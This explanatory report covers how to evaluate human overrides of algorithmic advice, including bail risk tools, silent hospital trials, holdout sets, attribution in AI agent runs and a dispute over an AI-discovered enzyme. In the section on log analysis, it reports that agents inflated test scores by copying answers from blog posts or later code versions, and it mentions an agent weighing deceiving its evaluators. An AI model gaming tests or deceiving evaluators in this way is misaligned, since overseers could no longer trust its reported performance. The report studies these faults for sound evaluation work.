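Goh and colleagues conclude that judges often depart from sound advice. They point out that 90% of the people whom the assessment recommended releasing and judges released came to every court date. This is good evidence about those people, but judges overrode the recommendation for 70% of defendants in violent felony cases, and those defendants may have differed in ways the assessment missed. Goh and colleagues also argue that judges gave too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the assessment had already counted. They may well be right, and comparing judges who receive similar cases could test this in a way that an override rate cannot.

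State law could also explain some of the overrides. It requires judges to base bail on what will bring the defendant back to court, but they must also consider certain listed factors, some of which are not in the assessment. Nearly all violent felonies are eligible for bail, so judges have more discretion to depart from a release recommendation in those cases.

Comparing boroughs does not solve the problem, because each borough has its own defendants and its own district attorney, whose bail requests may influence judges. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72% of release recommendations, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also more likely to release people when the assessment advised against it. This suggests that they were more lenient with most defendants, whatever the assessment recommended, and did not necessarily trust it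 more.

In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges released 26% of Black defendants and 43% of white defendants without conditions. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for differences such as criminal history, 9 points of this 17-percentage-point gap remained. People with the same recommendation therefore got different decisions, but the figures do not show how much of the remaining gap came from the judges' own bias, from prosecutors' requests or from facts missing from the data.

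Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* notes that Goh and colleagues did not observe hearings or survey judges. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether judges considered the assessment at all, so some apparent acceptances and overrides may come from judges who never opened it.

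## Withholding the recommendation at random

New York's records cannot show what its judges would have decided without the assessment, because the agency routinely sends it to them. A court can find out by calculating a recommendation for every case, showing it to the judge in a random subset, and recording every decision and outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for analysing such an experiment and applied it to Dane County.

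In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered new cases in sequence. Court staff calculated the risk scores for every case. They gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the arrestee's criminal history if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group or the other. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the arrestee's job, family or record.

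Because the numbering had nothing to do with the arrestees, the two groups contained the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. The comparison would still be fair if the judge's decisions depended on things that no researcher could see, such as what the defence lawyer said.

### Why the unknown part cancels out

The judge can err by releasing someone on a signature bond who then commits a new crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The records can show only the first kind of error, because of the selective labels problem.

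Let q be the share of arrestees who would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. The remaining share, 1 − q, would not. The judge either releases these people, which is correct, or imposes bail on them unnecessarily, so

unnecessary bail = (1 − q) − correct releases

The error rate is the sum of both kinds of error:

error rate = bad releases + unnecessary bail = 1 − q + bad releases − correct releases

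Nobody knows q, so nobody can calculate either group's error rate. But q is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels when an evaluator subtracts one group's error rate from the other's. To find the difference, the evaluator needs only bad releases minus correct releases in each group, and the records contain both kinds of release.

The early counts that Imai and colleagues published show how this works:

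| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Error rate | 70.0% − q | 68.2% − q |

q would be about 22% if none of the people on cash bail would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and about 47% if all of them would have. The judge's error rate without the recommendation could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 48%. The difference between the groups is about 2 percentage points whatever q is. With this many cases, the margin of sampling error is about ±7 points, so the counts give no good evidence that the recommendation helped or harmed.

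If unnecessary bail counts w times as much as a bad release, the unknown term becomes w(1 − q), which is still equal in the two groups and so still cancels.

The method also relies on arrestees not knowing whether the judge has seen the recommendation. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecutor and defence lawyer had access to the scores whenever the judge did. A defence lawyer could have told a client about the scores, and the trial cannot rule out that this changed how some arrestees behaved.

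### Why the formula alone can only be bounded

The formula did not set bail for any group in the trial. An evaluator can still compare it with the judge, because the staff recorded its recommendation for every case. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree.

In 162 of the 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. The arrestee's later conduct shows which of them was right. In another 70 cases, the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, so how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. The judge was right in all 70 if every arrestee would have committed a new crime, and the formula was right in all 70 if none would have. The difference between the judge's errors and the formula's could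 therefore vary by 140 cases, or about 15 percentage points.

When the judge did not see the recommendation, there were 89 cases of this kind, and the range based on that group alone would be about 19 points wide. Random assignment lets evaluators narrow it. Judges who saw the formula recommend a signature bond agreed a little more often, so more of those arrestees' outcomes are known, and those arrestees can stand in for similar people in the other group. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that their bounds, which combine the groups in this way, are the narrowest possible without further assumptions.

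### What the trial found

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports an increase in agreement of about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Its counts show that the recommendation moved decisions in both directions. When the judge saw the recommendation, the share of arrestees given cash bail rose from 43% to 52% among those for whom the formula recommended it, and fell from 15% to 11% among those for whom it recommended a signature bond. These shifts nearly cancelled out, and the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so someone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the judge ignored the formula.

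The extra agreement did not significantly change the error rate for new crimes, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which the formula recommended bail and cases in which it did not. They found no sign in either group that the judge was choosing the right recommendations to override.

The formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25%. Whether this makes the formula worse overall at predicting new crimes depends on how much each error matters. The data clearly favour the judge without the formula only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as releasing someone who commits a new crime. If the release is considered the worse error, the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not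 clearly favour the formula at any of the weights Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, which ranged from one hundredth to a hundred.

They also looked for cases in which showing the recommendation would help. The best rule they found showed it only for arrestees who had a warning flag for violence and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new crimes. Following this rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

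Their analysis used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present the results as an illustration of the method. The later summary by Danser and colleagues covers the whole trial, and its findings are consistent with theirs. Among arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crimes, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the scores and 58% when it did not. But 28% of arrestees committed a new crime in the group with scores and 27% in the group without, a difference that was not significant. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

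Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, or bail may have hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even far better bail decisions could not have reduced crime much. Better decisions could still have spared harmless people from paying bail, so an evaluation needs to count unnecessary bail as well as new crimes.

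### Why judges elsewhere lost to an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges in another city made worse decisions than an algorithm would have. The disagreement with the Dane County results may come partly from how each study treated strictness. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the formula's recommendations unchanged.

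The number of people for whom a formula recommends bail can determine whether it makes more errors than a judge. Suppose 20 of 100 arrestees would commit a crime if released. A formula ranks those 20 as the riskiest but recommends bail for the top 50, so it makes 30 errors. A judge imposes bail on 20 people, only 10 of them correctly, and misses the other 10 who would commit a crime, so the judge makes 20 errors. The judge makes fewer errors than the formula, but the formula would have made none if it had also been limited to 20 people.

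Comparing decision-makers at the same release rate also avoids having to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. If two decision-makers release the same number of people, the one who releases fewer people who offend must also detain fewer people who would not have. In Dane County, the formula was stricter than the judge, so a reader's view of the result depends on how they weigh the two errors.

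Strictness is probably not the whole explanation, because the Dane County tool also seems to have ranked people poorly. Danser and colleagues found that arrestees with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. But this comparison included only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. If the court kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the scores would look less informative than they were.

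The studies also measured different decisions and outcomes. In the other city, the choice was between release and detention, and misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest. In Dane County, the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, and neither determines whether someone is detained. Some people pay cash bail and go home, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority want them held. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes separately.

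The judges may have differed too. Raji and Liu describe the Dane County trial as having a single judge, while Danser and colleagues refer to "commissioners", the officials who hold these hearings. In the other city, about one judge in ten beat the algorithm, and Dane County's could have been as good as those. Laboratory evidence gives the algorithm some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it but still did much worse than the algorithm, though the participants were not judges making real decisions.

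The published results cannot show how much each of these differences matters. Dane County had too few judges to compare them with one another, and the other city never hid its recommendations. A court with many judges could learn more about this by withholding recommendations at random and then comparing its judges with the algorithm at equal release rates.

### When one case affects the next

The design treats each case separately, so it assumes that a judge's decision does not depend on whether she saw recommendations in other cases. Raji and Liu doubt this because a judge who gets a score in only half of her cases might ignore it to treat everyone consistently, although she would have used it if she got one in every case.

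They prove that the assumption fails under three simple models of behaviour:

- **Exposure:** The judge follows recommendations more readily when she sees them more often.
- **Limited capacity:** She follows them less readily as the number of high-risk warnings grows.
- **Low trust:** She follows them less readily after seeing the system make mistakes.

In an invented example of the first model, a formula recommends bail in 30% of cases that a judge would otherwise release, and never recommends release when she would impose bail. When she disagrees with a recommendation, her chance of following it is 20% plus 0.4 times the percentage of cases in which she sees a recommendation. If she sees recommendations in half of her cases, she follows those she disagrees with 40% of the time, and bail rises by 12 percentage points in the cases where she sees them. If she sees them in every case, she follows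 those she disagrees with 60% of the time, and bail rises by 18 points. The trial would correctly measure the 12-point rise, but bail would rise by 18 points if the court then used the formula in every case.

Under the second model the error is in the opposite direction, because a judge who sees every warning becomes less responsive than she was in the trial. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Noti and Chen that complicates the first model, since withholding advice in some cases made people rely on it more when they got it.

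Raji and Liu also simulated alternative trials with the Dane County data. When they varied how often each simulated judge saw the scores, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because a model determined how the simulated judges behaved, these results show how large the problem could be but don't measure its size in the actual trial.

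Imai and colleagues had tested for such effects in the real trial and found none. They checked whether the order of earlier cases with and without recommendations mattered. Raji and Liu point out that this test could not detect a response to the overall share of cases with recommendations, which stayed at about half throughout. Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may also have had too little data. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each arrestee's first case to make the assumption more plausible, but a judge could still remember other people's cases.

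Even if the objection is right, q still cancels, because the two groups contain the same mix of arrestees. The trial therefore still measures the effect of showing a recommendation to a judge who sees one in half of her cases. The effect might differ if she saw one in every case.

One response is to randomise judges, so that some always see recommendations and others never do. This avoids mixing the two conditions in one person's work, but it requires many judges, so a court with only one or two cannot do it.

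Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version called a stepped double wedge. One group has the system throughout, and another never has it. People in a third group start using it at different times, and people in a fourth start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing the groups shows what the system does on first use, how the effect changes as people get used to it, and how well people decide after losing it. Suppose a system raises accuracy by 5 points at first, but after a year habit has reduced accuracy by 8 points. Someone relying on a short trial would recommend the system even though it eventually does harm.

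Such a trial has to be large. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who come to agree with a system more as they use it. Their design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising each case when agreement rose by up to 20 percentage points, and about 3,700 when it rose by at most 5. Colleagues who discuss the system with each other cause a further problem, and avoiding it may require randomising whole hospitals. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes through repeated use.

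### Running a system silently

An organisation can also test a system on live cases without showing its output to the decision-makers. This is like running only the odd-numbered half of the Dane County trial. The organisation records what the system would have recommended and what people decided without seeing it, so no override can affect the results.

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which will need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that the model had an AUC of 0.90 on the hospital's older images. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients and kept the predictions from the doctors. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

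The team first suspected that differences in the new patients were the cause, since they were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The model was trained on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and after retraining the model reached about 0.91 on another set of new patients.

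If the model had gone straight into use, doctors might have quietly ignored it after noticing that it flagged everyone. Patients would then have received the same care as before, and a hospital that tracked only their outcomes might not have discovered the fault.

Smaller drops are common. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent test of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Most of the models scored several percentage points lower than they had on past data. One possible reason is that some data the developers had used were not yet in the live system when the models had to predict.

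Silent running cannot show how people would respond to the advice, which was the main question in Dane County. Ordinary care also still affects the outcomes used to judge the model. In Toronto, a kidney counted as blocked if the patient eventually had surgery, so the test measured how well the model predicted the surgeons' decisions. If the surgeons sometimes operated unnecessarily, a model that predicted those operations would have scored well.

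The delay can also put patients at risk. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers stored a model's predictions for 1,052 children's admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. That model predicted how long each child would stay, so hiding its output put nobody in obvious danger. Hiding a warning of cardiac arrest is harder to justify. Researchers who run such a model silently need to decide beforehand whether anyone will check its warnings in time to act, and acting on a warning will change the outcomes the researchers are trying to measure.

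### Keeping a group of cases untouched

Once a system is in use, an organisation can exclude a random group of cases, called a holdout set, from it. The outcomes in this group show what happens without the system's influence. Developers can use them to retrain a model without mistaking the results of successful treatment for low risk.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. For women in a holdout set, nobody would calculate the score at the first scan, and doctors would treat them as they did before the score existed.

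Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a holdout set, because doctors did not pick them at random.

The main objection is ethical. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), which proposed the idea earlier, warns that people in the holdout set lose any benefit the score would have brought them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives can be worse, because never updating a model, or retraining it on distorted data, gives everyone inaccurate scores.

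The size of the group is therefore a compromise. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients. Each held-out patient suffers one unit of harm from going without a score, and errors in a model trained on n held-out patients cause each of the others 100/n units. Holding out 100 patients gives a total harm of 10,000 units, because the model is so poor that it helps nobody. Holding out 5,000 gives 5,100. Holding out 1,000 is best and gives 1,900. Under their own assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N people. A population 1,000 times larger would have about 100 times the total harm, so the harm per person falls.

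A score may also influence care in the holdout set, even though it is withheld there. Doctors who have used it for years may have learned which patients it flags, and treat held-out patients accordingly.

Dane County kept a randomly selected group without scores for two and a half years. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 3, 2020 the county would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody. This was four years before Danser and colleagues summarised the final results, which showed no benefit. It also meant that if the tool or the way judges used it changed later, the county would have no current comparison group for measuring the effect.

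Withholding the scores helped some defendants and hurt others. If the judge had seen the recommendations in the 943 cases where they were withheld, and had responded as in the other group, the judge would have imposed cash bail on about 20 fewer of the people the formula recommended for a signature bond and about 30 more of those it recommended for cash bail. These are rough estimates, and nobody could have identified the individuals in advance.

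## Attribution when AI agents work with human approvals and edits

A court can withhold a recommendation at random because each case has one recommendation and one decision. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, and may search files, write code, run it and revise it over hundreds of steps. A person may approve some steps, edit others, restart the agent with new instructions, or run it several times and keep the best result. Edits, restarts and discarded results are all overrides, and the finished work may show no sign of them.

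A few corrections can make a large difference in a long task. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. Working alone, it would succeed in about 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰). If a person fixes half of its errors, the success rate rises to about 60% (0.975²⁰). That person overrides only 2.5% of steps, or one step in every two tasks, so an evaluator who saw only the override rate might think the agent hardly needed supervision.

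An edit also affects the steps that come after it. If a person corrects the agent's plan at step 3 of a 20-step task, the agent carries out the remaining 17 steps under the corrected plan. The agent may have done all 17 itself, but nobody knows how they would have gone under its original plan.

### Selecting among attempts

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find the cause of a software fault. She runs it five times, discards the first four answers and reports the fifth, which proves to be right. The agent's apparent success rate depends on what she reports:

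| What she reports | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| The fifth run only | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| All five runs, with the discarded ones counted as failures | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All five runs, after checking the discarded ones and finding that two were right | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The last row is possible because people also discard good work. She may have misjudged two of the answers or found them badly written.

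Five runs are also too few to measure the agent's accuracy. With one success in five, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 72%. If she rewrote her instructions after each failure, the first four runs tested different instructions from the fifth. The agent might do well with the final version, but she would then deserve some of the credit.

Collecting more tasks doesn't help if people still report only the best run of each. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of five runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and all five succeed with probability p⁵.

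| One run succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

A programmer who always recognised a right answer could make an agent that is right 20% of the time look right 67% of the time.

Most people judge answers imperfectly. Suppose an agent is right 20% of the time, and its user reruns it until an answer passes her check, which passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On average, 100 runs produce 18 right answers that pass and 8 wrong answers that pass, so 69% of the answers she reports are right. If her check passed right and wrong answers equally often, only 20% would be right. The rise from 20% to 69% therefore comes from her judgement, and she needs an average of nearly four runs for each answer she reports.

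### What logs add to a success rate

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that even a complete count of successes and failures can mislead. They use "log" to mean a record of what the agent received, what it did at each step, what it submitted and how the grader scored it. They read hundreds of logs from public tests of agents and compared what they found with reports from AI safety organisations.

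Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, or copied a fix from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. Others were too low. A scoring fault in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated the performance of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and in some tests errors in using tools accounted for about half of the failures or more. Poor solutions could also pass. The maintainers of the software projects in SWE-Bench, a test based on real programming problems, would have rejected half of the solutions that passed.

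Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They scored agents by the share of tasks completed in all five of five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this score to understate the agents' abilities by nearly 50%. The simulated customers made some of these errors, which counted against the agents. Real users can cause the same problem, for example by giving an agent the wrong booking number.

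Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make log analysis unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and some dangers never affect the result. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. They accept that methods for analysing logs are imperfect. Their examples show that these faults occur, but not how common they are among agents in general. When people supervise an agent, the log also has to include their approvals, their edits and the runs they discarded.

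### Which step made the difference

Different questions about the same action can have answers in different parts of a log. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's original request explains which reservation it chose. On the paper's test of 1,396 such questions, its best system identified the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best competing system. Automated tracing therefore still often fails, even with the full history available. A correct trace shows where a decision or detail came from, but the agent might have acted the same way without that source.

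To find out whether a step mattered, an evaluator can return to it, have the agent choose again, and compare the new results with the original. Mahale (2026) explains in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that this needs care because agents choose partly at random, so later steps may come out differently for reasons unrelated to the step under study.

Mahale illustrates the problem with an invented agent that takes four steps. The first and third have no effect on the result. The second retrieves a number, 0 or 1, with equal probability. The fourth, a tool call, returns the same number 90% of the time and the other number 10% of the time. The result is the average of these two numbers. In the original run both were 1, so the result was 1. The table shows how much the average result changes when the agent reruns one step, depending on how the evaluator treats the later steps.

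| Step repeated | Later steps use new random draws | Later steps reuse the original random draws | Later actions stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. No effect | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When steps are repeated with new random draws, the useless step 1 looks as important as the retrieval in step 2. Repeating step 1 makes the agent redo the retrieval too, and that alone lowers the average result to 0.5. Mahale calls this measure the marginal total effect and proves that steps 1 and 2 score the same on it in every run of the example.

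Reusing the original draws, a technique called common random numbers, fixes this. When step 1 changes, the retrieval still produces 1 and the result stays the same. When the retrieval changes to 0, which happens half the time, the tool call repeats the 0 and the result falls to 0.

The last column gives the direct effect. If the retrieval changes to 0 but the tool call stays at 1, the result is 0.5, so the average falls by 0.25. The retrieval's other 0.25 is its mediated effect, which comes from changing what the tool call does. This split is less certain than it looks because it relies on a combination the agent would rarely produce, a retrieval of 0 followed by a tool call of 1.

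Common random numbers can fail as well. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's number, so the result is 0.5 whether the retrieval produces 1 or 0. The measured effect of the retrieval is then zero, although it has a direct effect of 0.25 that the tool call cancels. The cancellation is exact only when the two numbers count equally.

Mahale's proposed specification requires developers to record the original random draws, because an evaluator needs them to tell a cancelled effect from a step that did nothing. Rerunning a step also requires access to the same model and a record of every action and the information the agent had at each point. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, may not be enough to reproduce a run, because a model's output can also vary with the other requests its server is processing.

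The evaluator also has to state which question the analysis answers, since different questions can lead to different but defensible answers. Mahale applied two methods to the same 60 runs. An earlier method by Shah, which identifies the point at which the outcome became settled, selected the tool call in all 60. Mahale's method, which identifies the step whose own action made the most difference, selected the retrieval in 52.

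Human approvals are harder to analyse by repeating steps, because an evaluator cannot ask the reviewer to decide again with no memory of the first decision. The evaluator can instead continue the run as if the reviewer had refused. That shows what the approval changed, but not how likely a refusal was. A reviewer who approves everything also resembles a case Mahale describes, in which a step always makes the same choice. Repeating such a step shows no effect, however important the step is.

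Mahale tested these measures only on the invented agent. The paper, written with the EU's record-keeping rules in mind, includes a plan for an experiment on a live system, but no suitable system was available.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

One dispute about a scientific discovery concerns both selection and human guidance. On September 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a DNA database. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*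 (The Express Tribune, 2026).

The announcement was about a system called ART, found in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) with a partner gene and a long series of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what ART does.

Anthropic's evidence for Claude's role is in a technical paper by six of its researchers, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues). The paper reports that the agents' session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and it links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

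Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that he thinks the finding matches their work. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, he said the team had studied these systems for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for three, but had not published its results.

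Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarises what he later told CNN. He called it "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more plausible that human direction and earlier scientific knowledge had played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

According to Anadolu Ajansı, Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. The first point does not contradict Rodríguez Mestre, whose work was unpublished. The other two, if true, rule out the most direct ways his work could have reached Anthropic's agents or researchers.

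There is support both for the view that humans guided the agents and for the view that the agents worked independently. According to Recul, Anthropic described its part as the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. But Yoon and colleagues also chose to search among reverse transcriptases, and they wrote in their paper that in bacteria these enzymes often occur with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, for taking a broad direction and then judging for themselves what mattered in the data.

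The dispute contains four questions, and each needs different records:

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| How closely did people guide the search? | Every version of the prompt and the software that ran the agents; any human messages during the search; transcripts of earlier searches, including abandoned ones |
| How much did people select? | The agents' own rankings of the candidates; who chose ART for laboratory tests, and why; results for the other 19 finalists |
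| Did the agents draw on the Copenhagen work? | The training data for the model they used; the Copenhagen accounts' privacy settings and access logs; everything the agents looked up |
| Who found the system first? | Dated drafts and conversations from Copenhagen; dated transcripts from Anthropic |

The transcripts are good evidence of how the agents singled out ART during the search. They can't show what the model had learned in training, or whether people had abandoned earlier searches, unless Anthropic kept the transcripts of those searches too. A model that had already seen a description of the repeats might write much the same comments as one noticing them for the first time. The internal signals support Anthropic's account to some extent, because they suggest that the model was responding to the DNA itself. But the same signals would probably also appear if someone had told the agents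 to look for repeats, so the prompts are still needed.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes the human input to another task more precisely. It reports that Claude analysed chemical test results when given a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence prompt. Claude calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. An outsider can judge from this how little guidance Claude had, but would also need the number of attempts to calculate a success rate.

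The agents could have found ART independently even if the Copenhagen records show that Rodríguez Mestre's team found it first. If the training data contained nothing from Copenhagen, Anthropic's biologists could still have steered the agents towards ART.

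## What a decision record must contain

Fuller records would make the dispute over ART easier to settle, but an organisation has to decide in advance to keep them because it usually cannot recreate them later. A doctor's choice of antibiotic needs a much shorter record, but someone still has to plan it in advance.

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum set of data for evaluating AI in hospitals. The set covers which patients were eligible for advice, whether the system was working, what it displayed and to whom, how the person responded, and what happened to the patient within a fixed period. The proposal is untested, and two of its four authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software. But most of these fields would have helped with problems in earlier studies of overrides.

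### What each field is for

The inputs and the software version help an evaluator separate bad advice from bad data. The record must include the inputs as they were when the software ran, because a later rerun may use corrected figures and produce advice that nobody saw at the time. If someone changes an input and runs the software again, the record must include both runs, so that an evaluator can see, for example, that a pretrial officer tried two answers to the question about employment. The record must also include the software version, because an update can change the advice for an identical case. If a hospital updates its software in June and errors fall in July, an evaluator who doesn't know which version was used might credit the doctors for the improvement.

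The organisation should store the recommendation exactly as it appeared, including any score, colour or warning label. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when the state added a recommendation to the risk levels they were already shown, and a record of the risk level alone would not have shown why.

Software can also log when the recommendation appeared on the screen, whether the person opened it and when they closed it. These entries help separate rejected advice from ignored advice, and both from advice that never appeared because of a fault. They cannot prove that anyone read the advice, so "displayed" and "opened" are more accurate field names than "seen". If a doctor signed an order before the advice appeared, the advice cannot have influenced that order.

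If a person records a first judgement before the advice appears, an evaluator can distinguish agreement from deference and calculate the weight of advice. Asking for this judgement takes time and can change how people respond, so an organisation may prefer to ask in only some cases. In the other cases, the record should contain "not asked", because a blank could also mean that the person had no opinion.

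The record should take the final action from the system that carried it out, such as the pharmacy's dispensing system or the jail's release log. A click on an alert is a poor substitute, as the gap between the alert log and the medical records in Seoul showed. If the recommendation is text, the organisation should keep both the draft and the signed version. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn against using the amount of editing to measure quality, because a doctor may sign an unedited note that contains an error. They suggest having clinicians review a sample and checking for changed doses and negations. Cutting "no" from "no chest pain" is a small edit that could change the treatment.

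The record also needs the identity or role of everyone who handled the recommendation. In San Diego, nurses answered the sepsis alerts but physicians decided on treatment, so a single "user" field would have mixed up the two. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that a senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may point to different problems. The alerts may be too crude for the specialist, while the junior doctor may be relying on them too much.

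The reason for an override helps an evaluator judge whether it counts against the recommendation. "Patient is allergic" suggests that the advice was wrong, while "no time today" does not. Stated reasons are often inaccurate, so the evaluator should check them against the other fields where possible. The record should also show when the reason was entered, because a doctor who explains an override after the patient has got worse may give a different reason than they would have given at the time.

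All these times should come from synchronised clocks. If the pharmacy's clock is two minutes slow, an order that followed a recommendation can appear to come before it.

The outcome field needs a fixed follow-up period and a way to mark outcomes that nobody could observe. If a court enters "no missed court date" for a defendant who was in jail, the detention looks like a success.

Every eligible case needs a record, even if no recommendation appeared. Otherwise the data will omit cases such as a nurse programming an infusion pump by hand. If the organisation withholds some recommendations at random, each record should show which group the case was in. Kirchhoff and colleagues stress that logs alone do not establish what caused an outcome and recommend combining them with randomised trials or other suitable study designs.

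### An example record

In this invented case, software advises a doctor on treating a 71-year-old woman with a urinary infection. It recommends nitrofurantoin, a drug unsuitable for people whose kidneys work poorly. Doctors measure kidney function with the eGFR, and a lower number means worse function.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Visit 40718, 2 June; eligible for antibiotic advice; recommendation not withheld |
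| Inputs | Taken at 09:58:10. Age 71; no drug allergies; eGFR 62, measured on 3 March |
| Software version | Antibiotic adviser 4.2, with the hospital's rules of 1 May |
| First judgement | Nitrofurantoin, entered at 10:04:31 |
| Recommendation as shown | "Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for 5 days. Based on eGFR 62 (3 March)." |
| Display | On screen at 10:05:02; opened at 10:05:09; closed at 10:06:15 |
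| Final action | Cefalexin 500 mg twice daily for 7 days; signed at 10:08:47; dispensed at 10:41:20 (pharmacy system) |
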